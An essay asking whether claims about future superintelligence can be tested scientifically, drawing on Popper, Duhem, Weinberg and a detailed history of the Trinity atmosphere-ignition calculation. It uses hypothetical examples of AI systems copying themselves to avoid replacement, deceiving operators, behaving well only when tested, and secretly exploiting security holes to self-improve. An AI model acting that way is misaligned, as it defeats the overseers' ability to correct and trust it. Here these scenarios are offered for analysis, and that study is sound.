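# Can the Scientific Method Be Applied to Claims About Future Advanced AI?

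## The objection that claims about future AI are not science

The scientific method is a loose family of procedures for proposing explanations, working out what would follow if they were true, and comparing the results with observations. Researchers mostly apply it to claims about things that already exist. But some of the most consequential claims about artificial intelligence (AI) concern superintelligence, a kind of AI system that nobody has built and that would be much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

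People who warn about superintelligence mostly worry about misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence could escape human control and, on the gravest view, kill everyone, so that developers and governments should act before such a system exists. Some critics dispute the evidence for this. Others hold that evidence does not come into it, because the claims are not of a kind that science can assess. Their objection, at its barest, runs:

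1. Science tests hypotheses by observation.
2. Nobody can observe future AI systems.
3. Claims about future AI systems are therefore not science.

Critics were calling concerns about future AI unscientific before ChatGPT was released. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collected the words they had used, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "magical thinking". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the risk is real and likens the critics to people who reject other sciences. His list is therefore good evidence that critics made the charge, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they were right.

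### Andreessen's argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the objection its best-known form in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published on the website of his firm, a16z, in June 2023. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and complained that the people sounding the alarm mostly had no answer. He made the same case in a long interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to break that interview and several hundred others into premises and conclusions. Two models worked separately from a summary of each interview, and a third compared and merged their results. Two doctoral students later accepted 196 of 200 such reconstructions without reservation, but they checked them against the summaries, which language models had also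 written. The premises are a fair guide to what Andreessen argued, but they don't show how he worded it.

In the reconstruction, he gives three reasons for concluding that arguments about uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation. First, he argues that they lack testable hypotheses and predictive models and can't be falsified, and that anything with these defects is religious speculation, not science. Second, he argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, with the unstated premise that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. Third, he finds a contradiction in the idea of a machine capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

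Only the point about testing bears on whether science can address the question. If the idea contradicts itself, nobody needs an experiment to show that it is false, and asking for extraordinary proof grants that some sort of proof could exist. Andreessen's essay also opens with a prediction, that AI "will not destroy the world", about systems that nobody has observed either. If that disqualifies the warning as science, it also disqualifies his prediction, and Andreessen would have to rely on the burden of proof to explain why reassurance should be the default.

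Truong and colleagues compared Andreessen's argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades. They traced the disagreement to two independent questions, whether the warnings have any testable content and whether the story of an AI system escaping its operators is coherent. They found a different disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning. LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually and that engineers will add safeguards as they go, which he says is how jet engines became safe. He treats the warnings as mistaken forecasts and offers evidence against them. A sceptic about AI risk therefore does not need Andreessen's premise that the warnings are untestable, and one who argues as LeCun does cannot consistently adopt it.

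### Hypotheses, theories and what can refute them

An everyday example shows how the parts of a test fit together. A baker finds an old packet of yeast and suspects that it is dead. That suspicion is a hypothesis, a specific claim that may be true or false. The baker also relies on a theory, a general account of how something works: living yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, which makes dough rise. Together, the hypothesis and the theory imply that a spoonful of this yeast in warm, sugared water will not foam. The baker mixes a cup, waits ten minutes and checks it for foam. This check is the observation, and from it the baker learns something about a loaf that has not been baked yet. The cup is a stand-in, a system that can be tested now in place of a future one.

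The hypothesis that the yeast was dead is falsifiable because a possible observation, foam, would have contradicted it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He started from an asymmetry in logic. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. On this view, a theory gains standing when the things it rules out don't happen, and it is more informative the more it rules out. The claim "Advanced AI could be dangerous" rules out nothing. A more informative claim would be "Every system trained by this method will try to copy itself when it learns that its operators plan to replace it", which rules out so much that one well-run trial could refute it.

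Popper thought that an unfalsifiable claim could still be meaningful and even true. His usual example was atomism, a speculation that stayed untestable for two thousand years and then became physics. His criterion also gives an odd result for the two predictions about the end of the world. "Some AI system will one day destroy humanity" has no deadline, so no number of safe years would contradict it. Andreessen's prediction that no AI system ever will is falsifiable in form, since the catastrophe would contradict it. His prediction therefore does better than the warning by Popper's test, but this can't help anyone decide between them, because nobody would be left to record the result.

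Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone. The baker's prediction that the cup will not foam also requires that no live yeast from a fresher packet clung to the spoon and that the white powder in the bowl was sugar, not baking powder, which fizzes in warm water. These further conditions, which a theory needs before it yields a prediction, are called auxiliary assumptions. If the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A1, A2 and A3 together imply an observation O, and O fails to appear, logic shows only that at least one of the four is false, not which one.

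When a prediction fails, the error may be in the theory or in an auxiliary assumption, and astronomy has examples of both. Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory implied, so Urbain Le Verrier rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets and calculated where an unseen one must lie. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Le Verrier explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which gave way to Einstein's in 1915. Popper held that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption if the change exposes them to a new test. Both of Le Verrier's changes met this condition, because he told observers where to look for the planet he proposed.

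Claims about AI are unusually prone to this difficulty. Suppose someone predicts that capable systems will deceive their operators, and a system available today does not. The forecaster can answer that the system was not capable enough, or that it noticed the test and behaved well on purpose. Either answer may be correct, but Popper's rule allows it only if the forecaster also says how capable a system would have to be, or how to tell whether a system has noticed a test.

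Popper also separated scientific predictions from prophecies. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he contrasted a forecast that a typhoon is coming with the advice that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. The advice is a conditional prediction, a claim of the form "if this is built in this way, that will follow", which does not imply that anyone will build it. Engineers routinely make such predictions. By "prophecy" Popper meant above all an unconditional forecast of the course of history, and he thought science could support long-range unconditional forecasts only for systems that are isolated and repeat themselves, as the solar system nearly is. "Superintelligence will disempower humanity in the 2030s" is a prophecy in this sense. "A system trained in this way, with these abilities and this access, will seek more access" is a conditional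 prediction, and people can examine it without agreeing on whether or when anyone will build the system.

### Studying what nobody can see

The premise that science tests hypotheses by observation is true only if read broadly. If scientists had to observe the thing their hypothesis is about, much of established science would not count as science.

In 1900 some eminent physicists and chemists still did not believe in atoms because nobody had seen one. Einstein showed in 1905 how to count them without seeing them. A speck of matter suspended in water jitters because molecules strike it unevenly from all sides. He derived that the average squared distance it moves along one direction after time t equals 2Dt, where D = RT / (6πηrN). Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the water, r the radius of the speck and N the number of molecules in a standard quantity of substance.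 An experimenter can measure everything in the two formulas except N, and then solve for N. Jean Perrin did the measurements from 1908 and got a value in the range of 6 to 7 × 10²³, in fair agreement with estimates from unrelated phenomena such as radioactivity and the blue of the sky. Wilhelm Ostwald, the best-known doubter among the chemists, accepted atoms in 1909 without having seen one, because their observed consequences were very hard to explain otherwise.

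Scientists also cannot directly observe events in the deep past, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of Italian clay from the time of that extinction contained about thirty times the usual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth. Other geologists then found quartz grains with fractures of the kind a violent shock produces, and in the early 1990s they identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

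The philosopher Carol Cleland, in papers of 2001 and 2002, explained why historical sciences such as geology and palaeontology succeed as often as they do. An event leaves many traces, and a small share of them is usually enough to establish that it happened. A burnt house leaves ash, smoke stains, an insurance file and neighbours who remember, and an investigator can lose most of these and still know that there was a fire. Historical scientists therefore look for a trace that one rival explanation accounts for and the others do not, which Cleland calls a smoking gun. Predicting an event from its causes is harder, because knowing some of them is often not enough. A short circuit burns a house down only if there is something flammable nearby, the fuse fails and nobody is home, so an investigator who knows only about the short circuit cannot tell whether a fire will follow. Superintelligence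 has left no traces, and anyone reasoning about it knows some of the causes and must guess at the rest. The success of the historical sciences is therefore only a limited reason to trust such predictions.

The future climate is a closer comparison because, like future AI, it has left no traces. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface by a little over 2°C and cool the stratosphere. Later measurements showed the stratosphere cooling, which helped distinguish the effect of carbon dioxide from that of a brighter sun, which would warm both. Climate projections are also conditional, giving the temperatures to expect if emissions follow a particular path. This allowed Zeke Hausfather and colleagues to separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions when they checked 17 projections from 1970 to 2007 in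 a 2020 study. Ten projections matched the warming that followed. Fourteen matched after the team corrected for the modellers' guesses about emissions and other outside influences, which were auxiliary assumptions and not part of the physics.

Climate modellers, however, study a planet they can already measure, using physical laws they can check in a laboratory. There is no equally secure theory of how a machine's abilities and aims depend on its training. These cases still show that scientists need to observe the consequences of a hypothesis but can often do without observing its subject. Andreessen's question about the testable hypothesis is still a good one. To answer it, people making a claim must derive something from it that others can check now. Some of them may be able to do so, a possibility the three-line argument ruled out.

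### Two limits that remain

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because someone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. This argument counts against forecasts of technology in particular, and it applies to any predictor, human or machine, that tries to anticipate its own later results.

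If superintelligence depends on ideas that nobody has yet had, Popper's argument seems to undermine any prediction of when it will arrive. It equally undermines any claim to have scientific grounds for saying that superintelligence will never arrive, since that also requires knowing which ideas lie ahead. Popper wrote that his argument left room for testing social theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The argument also concerns the content of discoveries, so one may still extrapolate a trend in what machines can do without knowing how engineers will keep it going, though Popper would have added that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

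However, conditional predictions avoid this objection only if their conditions are specific. "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will be misaligned" doesn't specify how the system is built, and the outcome may depend on methods no one has discovered yet. A forecaster who adds "with methods like today's" specifies part of the condition and gives critics something definite to examine.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, described another limit in the essay "Science and Trans-Science" (1972). He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. His first example was the genetic harm from very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that about 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should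 raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg reported that checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

A rough calculation shows where the 8 billion comes from. Let p be the share of unexposed mice born with a new mutation in the genes under study, and let n be the number of mice in each of two groups, one exposed and one not. The exposed group should contain about 0.005pn extra mutants. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary by about √(2pn). To be detectable at the 95 per cent level, the extra mutants must exceed 1.645 times that variation, which gives n = 2 × 1.645² / (0.005² × p). With p at about 1 in 19,000, close to the rate Oak Ridge geneticists had found for the seven genes they tracked, n is about 4.1 billion, so the two groups together need a little over 8 billion mice. The number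 needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a tenth of the dose would need a hundred times as many mice.

Weinberg's other examples included the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. He pointed out that measuring a probability that small would require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Nobody would call either question religious speculation. Each has a true answer, and we can describe the observation that would settle it, so the relevant claims are falsifiable in Popper's sense even though we can't make the observation in practice. Regulators extrapolate from high radiation doses, where there are data, to low doses, where there are none. The shape of the line they draw is an auxiliary assumption that nobody can check at low doses. Researchers who reason from today's AI systems to much stronger ones also extrapolate beyond their data, with less reason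 to trust the result. Andreessen's choice between science and religion leaves out questions of this kind, and many questions about superintelligence seem likely to be among them.

### Three obstacles and three kinds of claim

The premise that nobody can observe future AI systems runs together three obstacles, which call for different remedies.

The simplest form of the objection is that the system does not exist yet. The same is true of every bridge before it is built, and engineers study it using theory, scale models and tests of materials. These methods depend on external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Wind tunnel tests of a model bridge have a good deal of external validity because engineers know how forces change with size. People disagree about how well results from present-day language models would hold for a superintelligence.

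A decisive test of a claim about future AI can also be dangerous. One could find out whether a superintelligence would kill everyone by building one, and the physicists who asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere were in the same position. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that even indirect evidence about the risk typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk if it exists, so researchers should also look for theoretical approaches. The strength of this argument depends on how common the exceptions are. Experiments on weak systems are safe but may reveal little. Using stronger systems may reveal more but is more dangerous, and nobody knows whether there is a range in between where the results are informative and the danger is small.

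The last obstacle is that the outcome happens only once. Biologists can count past introductions to learn which introduced species do harm, but there are no past superintelligences to count. A forecaster must therefore borrow a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often an outcome occurs, and people disagree about which one fits. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about this in the comparison by Truong and colleagues. LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies that this record consists of mistakes people survived, and that extinction allows no second attempt.

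How much each obstacle matters depends on the kind of claim being made about AI, and Yudkowsky's interview with Fridman, in the same reconstruction, contains all three main kinds. The first claim, about what AI will be able to do, is that a sufficiently intelligent system could find holes in the security around it. Researchers can give today's systems a version of this task, score the results, and repeat the test on each new model. The second, about how AI will behave, is that such a system would rather exploit a hole than ask its operators for help, because asking is slow and might alert them. This is harder to test, since a system may act differently when it is stronger or when it can tell that someone is watching. The third, about what will follow for the world, is that the system would then secretly improve itself until it could kill everyone. All three obstacles apply in full to this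 claim, and a claim of this kind drew the charge of unfalsifiability against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in 2025.

The claims in Yudkowsky's argument also form a chain, in which his conclusion about what happens to the world depends on what AI systems can do and how they behave. Good evidence that he is wrong about either would undercut that conclusion before anyone could observe the outcome. If the evidence showed he was right about both, he would still have to argue that those abilities and behaviors lead to the outcome he predicts.

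## Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the physicists building the bomb asked whether the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They could only test this directly by setting off a bomb, so they relied on calculation. People on both sides of the argument about AI now cite this episode, often getting the details wrong.

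The bombs of 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium and plutonium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusion, in which they merge. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse at an appreciable rate only when they are hot enough to collide very fast. A fission bomb makes the air around it very hot, and nearly four fifths of air is nitrogen, whose nuclei are light enough to fuse in principle.

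### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called a small group of theorists to Berkeley to review the theory of the bomb. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) report in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of Los Alamos, that much of the discussion concerned a second weapon that Edward Teller had been considering. It would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

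That idea raised the question of what a fission bomb might ignite by accident. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, discussed this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan later published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe recalled that Teller came to the office one day and pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether the nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back.

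Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that Oppenheimer set out on his journey from Los Alamos in July 1943. Bethe's date of 1942 fits better, because the question arose that summer, before anyone had chosen the Los Alamos site. Ball also quotes a 1982 interview in which Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". Bethe was recalling these events forty and fifty years later, after he had turned out to be right, so his memories may make the question look more quickly settled than it was. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of his main arguments for a separate laboratory. Once that laboratory existed, Teller's group took up the problem again, with the physicist Emil Konopinski doing much of the work.

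According to Hawkins and colleagues, the wartime calculations showed that however hot the air became, it would lose energy faster than the reaction supplied it. At 3 million electron volts (MeV) per particle, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was 100 times the one at which the physicists expected deuterium to start burning, and even further above any temperature in a fission bomb.

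People usually cite a different document, the Los Alamos report LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, which took place at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, though some popular accounts say it appeared six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the official history, was probably describing that earlier work, since he signed his preface on 6 August 1946, shortly before LA-602, and his numbers differ from the ones in it.

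On the day of the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimate, the wartime calculation and the agreement of the few people who had gone through them, but no measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to make its risk look small, but he was right that the extrapolation had been long.

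Just before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe it would and was trying to relieve the tension. Bethe worried instead that morning that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a leader of the wartime research effort, wrote afterwards that the flash lasted so long that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

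### Three in a million

In a 1959 article about the bomb in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, the novelist Pearl Buck recounted a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the famous passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been calculated at more than about three in one million, and that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and both versions still circulate.

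There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated either. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Ball points out in Nautilus that many of the quotations in her article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Both the official history and LA-602 compare a rate of energy gain with a rate of energy loss, and neither contains a probability. To turn a margin of 60 into a probability, someone would have had to estimate how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much. It would also be a strange coincidence if the answer had landed just under the limit Compton had set. It seems more likely that Compton gave three in a million as a risk he could have accepted, and that Buck mistook it for a result.

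The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied there, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory also said, in *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe*, that even bombs of unrealistically high yield could not ignite the air or the sea.

Bethe's reply is right about the physics. If the theory is correct, ignition is impossible, and it makes no sense to ask how often it would happen. But the reply leaves out the probability that the theory or the calculation was wrong, which someone at the 1945 test could reasonably have put above zero.

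### The calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller started from a condition for disaster. A reaction spreads only if each new region of air it reaches gains energy faster than it loses it. They worked out both rates for a range of temperatures and took the ratio, which they called the safety factor:

S = (energy lost per second) / (energy gained per second)

If S is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out. They knew some of the quantities poorly, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was doubt.

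For the gain, they considered the reactions that can follow when two nitrogen nuclei collide. The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus in the air, is

G = ½ n σ v Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ the target area that one nucleus presents to another (its cross section), v their average relative speed and Q the energy that one reaction releases. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. They put n at 4 × 10¹⁹. For Q they used 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and they assumed that every reaction releases this much, though several release less. For σ they used 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which amounts to assuming that every pair of nuclei that touch will react. Speed rises with the square root of temperature, so with these inputs G comes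 to about 420,000 × √T MeV per second, where T is the temperature in MeV.

Most of the energy is lost as light. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating anything nearby. The three physicists calculated the rate of loss by finding, for each temperature of the nuclei, the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

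At low temperatures the losses are thousands of times greater than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. They called this the "only disquieting feature" of the result. If nitrogen had reacted 60 per cent faster than they assumed, gains would have matched losses at that temperature. But they had assumed a rate about as high as it could be. Later measurements suggest that the true cross section stays below 1 barn, and that correction alone would raise the ratio above 3.

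A bomb would also have to get the air that hot. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller hot region would lose much of the energy it produced. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 4 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits, so this heating would require more than a million kilograms. The three physicists thought that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the nuclei, which raises the amount above a hundred million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that split in the Trinity bomb.

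They also considered reactions that yield only heavier nuclei, which stop within about 7 metres. The hot region could then be about 500 times smaller, but each reaction would release less energy and the safety factor would be higher. A hydrogen bomb worried them more than a fission bomb because less of its energy goes into radiation. Even so, they estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere.

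A bomb on that scale would also lose energy through Compton scattering, in which light collides with electrons on its way out of a large hot region. When the electrons are extremely hot, the light tends to gain energy from them, so more energy leaves as radiation. These collisions are more frequent in larger regions. The team estimated that this loss would stop a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

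Their conclusion was more guarded than many retellings suggest. They left open a "distant possibility" that a more complex kind of burning could sustain itself, and added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe because of the shock and the radioactivity. They ended by writing that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a fuller treatment that ruled out ignition of both the air and the sea. They calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium as the real one contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

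### What the stars add

A few months before LA-602, the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, at least one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that the sea might ignite. He had no mechanism to propose, but he argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens far beyond existing experience, so it was hard to justify any risk of so large a disaster.

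Bethe (1946) answered such concerns in the *Bulletin* that March, partly by citing observations of stars. The air or water around a bomb of that time reached about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars. If their nuclei reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would shine more brightly than they do. The reactions that power stars are extremely slow. The sun would need several million years to use up its carbon if the reactions did not replace it, which Bethe estimated was too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. A star stays hot despite these slow reactions because it is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small hot patch of sea would lose its heat at once.

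The comparison partly answers Bridgman's worry, because stars would reveal a reaction that no physicist had thought of. But it has two limits. First, as Bethe pointed out, nobody had measured the temperature inside a star. The figure of 20 million degrees was an auxiliary assumption drawn from theory, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence for the calculation. Second, the worst case in LA-602 is nearly 6,000 times hotter than the centre of a star. The stars therefore provide no evidence about a bomb that could reach such temperatures, and Bethe wrote that anyone planning to test a much improved bomb would have to redo the calculation.

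He also said he trusted the theory because the particles around a bomb move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. He was therefore extending the theory to lower energies, where it had always agreed with measurement. He would have been much more cautious about extending it to higher energies, where he was sure physicists would find new phenomena.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and releases tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, although it made up more than half of the lithium. But very fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and left a neutron free to go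 on reacting. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of the crew died that September.

The scientists who underestimated Castle Bravo's yield were experts in the same field as the ignition team, and they had nine more years of experimental results to draw on. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020), one right and one wrong, but warned against concluding that there had been an even chance of ignition. The size of the error is also worrying, because Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, while the smallest safety factor in LA-602 was 1.6.

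The Bravo designers, however, wanted the most accurate yield they could get, so omitting a reaction made their answer too low. The ignition team wanted an upper limit. They assumed that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 MeV, so a nitrogen reaction they had overlooked could hardly have pushed the total above their limit. The bomb also fell short of heating enough air by a factor of about a hundred million, and an error the size of Bravo's makes little difference to that margin. The comparison still shows that a competent team can unknowingly leave out something important, which was Bridgman's point.

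### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, turned this point into a formula in "Probing the Improbable" (2010). Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number a safety study normally reports. The second term covers model error, the possibility that the theory or calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

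Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The case where the study is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. To lower it, the researchers would have to make a flaw less likely, by having other people check the work or by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions.

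One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg found that journals retract about six in every 100,000 scientific papers, and argued that the share with serious flaws must be much higher, since most errors never lead to a retraction.

In the formula's terms, Bethe was giving P(X|A) when he said ignition was impossible, and zero was the right value. With the same guesses for the other two quantities, the risk at Trinity would still have been one in ten million. That is well under the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, but with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to an expected loss of some 230 lives, not counting anyone born later. These inputs are only illustrative. In 1945 there was a strong case for a smaller P(X|not A), because most possible flaws in the argument would not have made its conclusion false.

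The formula matters only when there was already some reason to worry, and Teller had given one for the atmosphere igniting. P(X|not A) is the risk that a reasonable person would assign if the safety argument had never existed, and it is minute for most imagined disasters. The formula therefore doesn't let anyone obstruct an experiment just by imagining a disaster and doubting the proof that it won't happen.

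### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders faced a similar problem, but unlike the Los Alamos team, they could check their theory against collisions in nature. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, critics suggested that its collisions might create small black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that would convert everything they touched. Theory made both very unlikely, but the conditions were at the edge of what anyone had studied. In 1999, the laboratory's reviewers therefore added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been striking the Moon for billions of years with energies like those in the collider without destroying it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, made the same argument in 2008 for its Large Hadron Collider, and estimated that cosmic rays had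 already produced the equivalent of about a million of its experiments on Earth.

This argument depends less on a correct theory, because the Moon would have been at risk whatever the mechanism. But it needs the auxiliary assumption that natural collisions are like artificial ones in every way that matters, which was not quite true of the collisions first considered. Anything a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Moon, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave something almost at rest, which the Earth's gravity could hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole of the relevant kind. Astronomers observe many such stars that have survived to a great age.

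A deeper objection, known as observer selection, is that nobody can observe a disaster that leaves no observers. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, people on the surviving ones would see an unbroken record of safety. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The objection is weaker for evidence from distant stars, because people could be alive to notice that those had vanished. But it applies fully to a third scenario, in which a collision tips empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

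Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" (2005). If disasters of that sort were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their part of the universe, but the Earth formed rather late. They used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

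Countries have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear weapons without igniting the atmosphere, but this record also needs to be treated with caution as evidence of safety, because nobody would have survived an ignition to count the tests. Survivors can use measurements that might have come out differently without killing everyone. If nitrogen reacted much more readily than theory implies, some of it might have burned near the largest explosions and then gone out, and the yields would have been too high for the fuel in the bombs. The yield at Castle Bravo was higher than predicted, and physicists traced the excess to the lithium in the bomb's fuel.

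### The comparison with AI

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) made the ignition story familiar, and people who work on AI have drawn at least three lessons from it. One is that scientists gambled with everyone's life and were lucky. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the air and had tested the bomb anyway. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into taking similar risks. A second lesson is that careful people calculate the risk before they act. In 2025 Tegmark and three students proposed that AI developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very capable system. The third is that experts once feared the end of the world and nothing happened, so warnings about AI can be dismissed too.

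Zhao's version gets the history partly wrong. The element was nitrogen, and by the time of the test the physicists had concluded that it would not ignite. He is more accurate about who decided. The people who judged the risk were building the bomb, in secret, during a war they thought they might lose. Daniel Ellsberg reported in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that they told the civilian authorities about the risk. AI companies also do much of the assessment of their own systems while racing one another. Tegmark's proposal doesn't depend on the history, but Compton is an odd person to name it after, since he probably never calculated such a probability and, by Bethe's account, never saw the calculations that settled the question.

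All three lessons leave out how much the physicists knew about the mechanism. They knew that the atmosphere could ignite only if the reaction gained more energy than it lost, and they could estimate both quantities. People who fear misalignment can also list conditions for a disaster, such as a system's ability to resist correction, but they have no secure theory of how training shapes a system, so they cannot calculate a safety factor.

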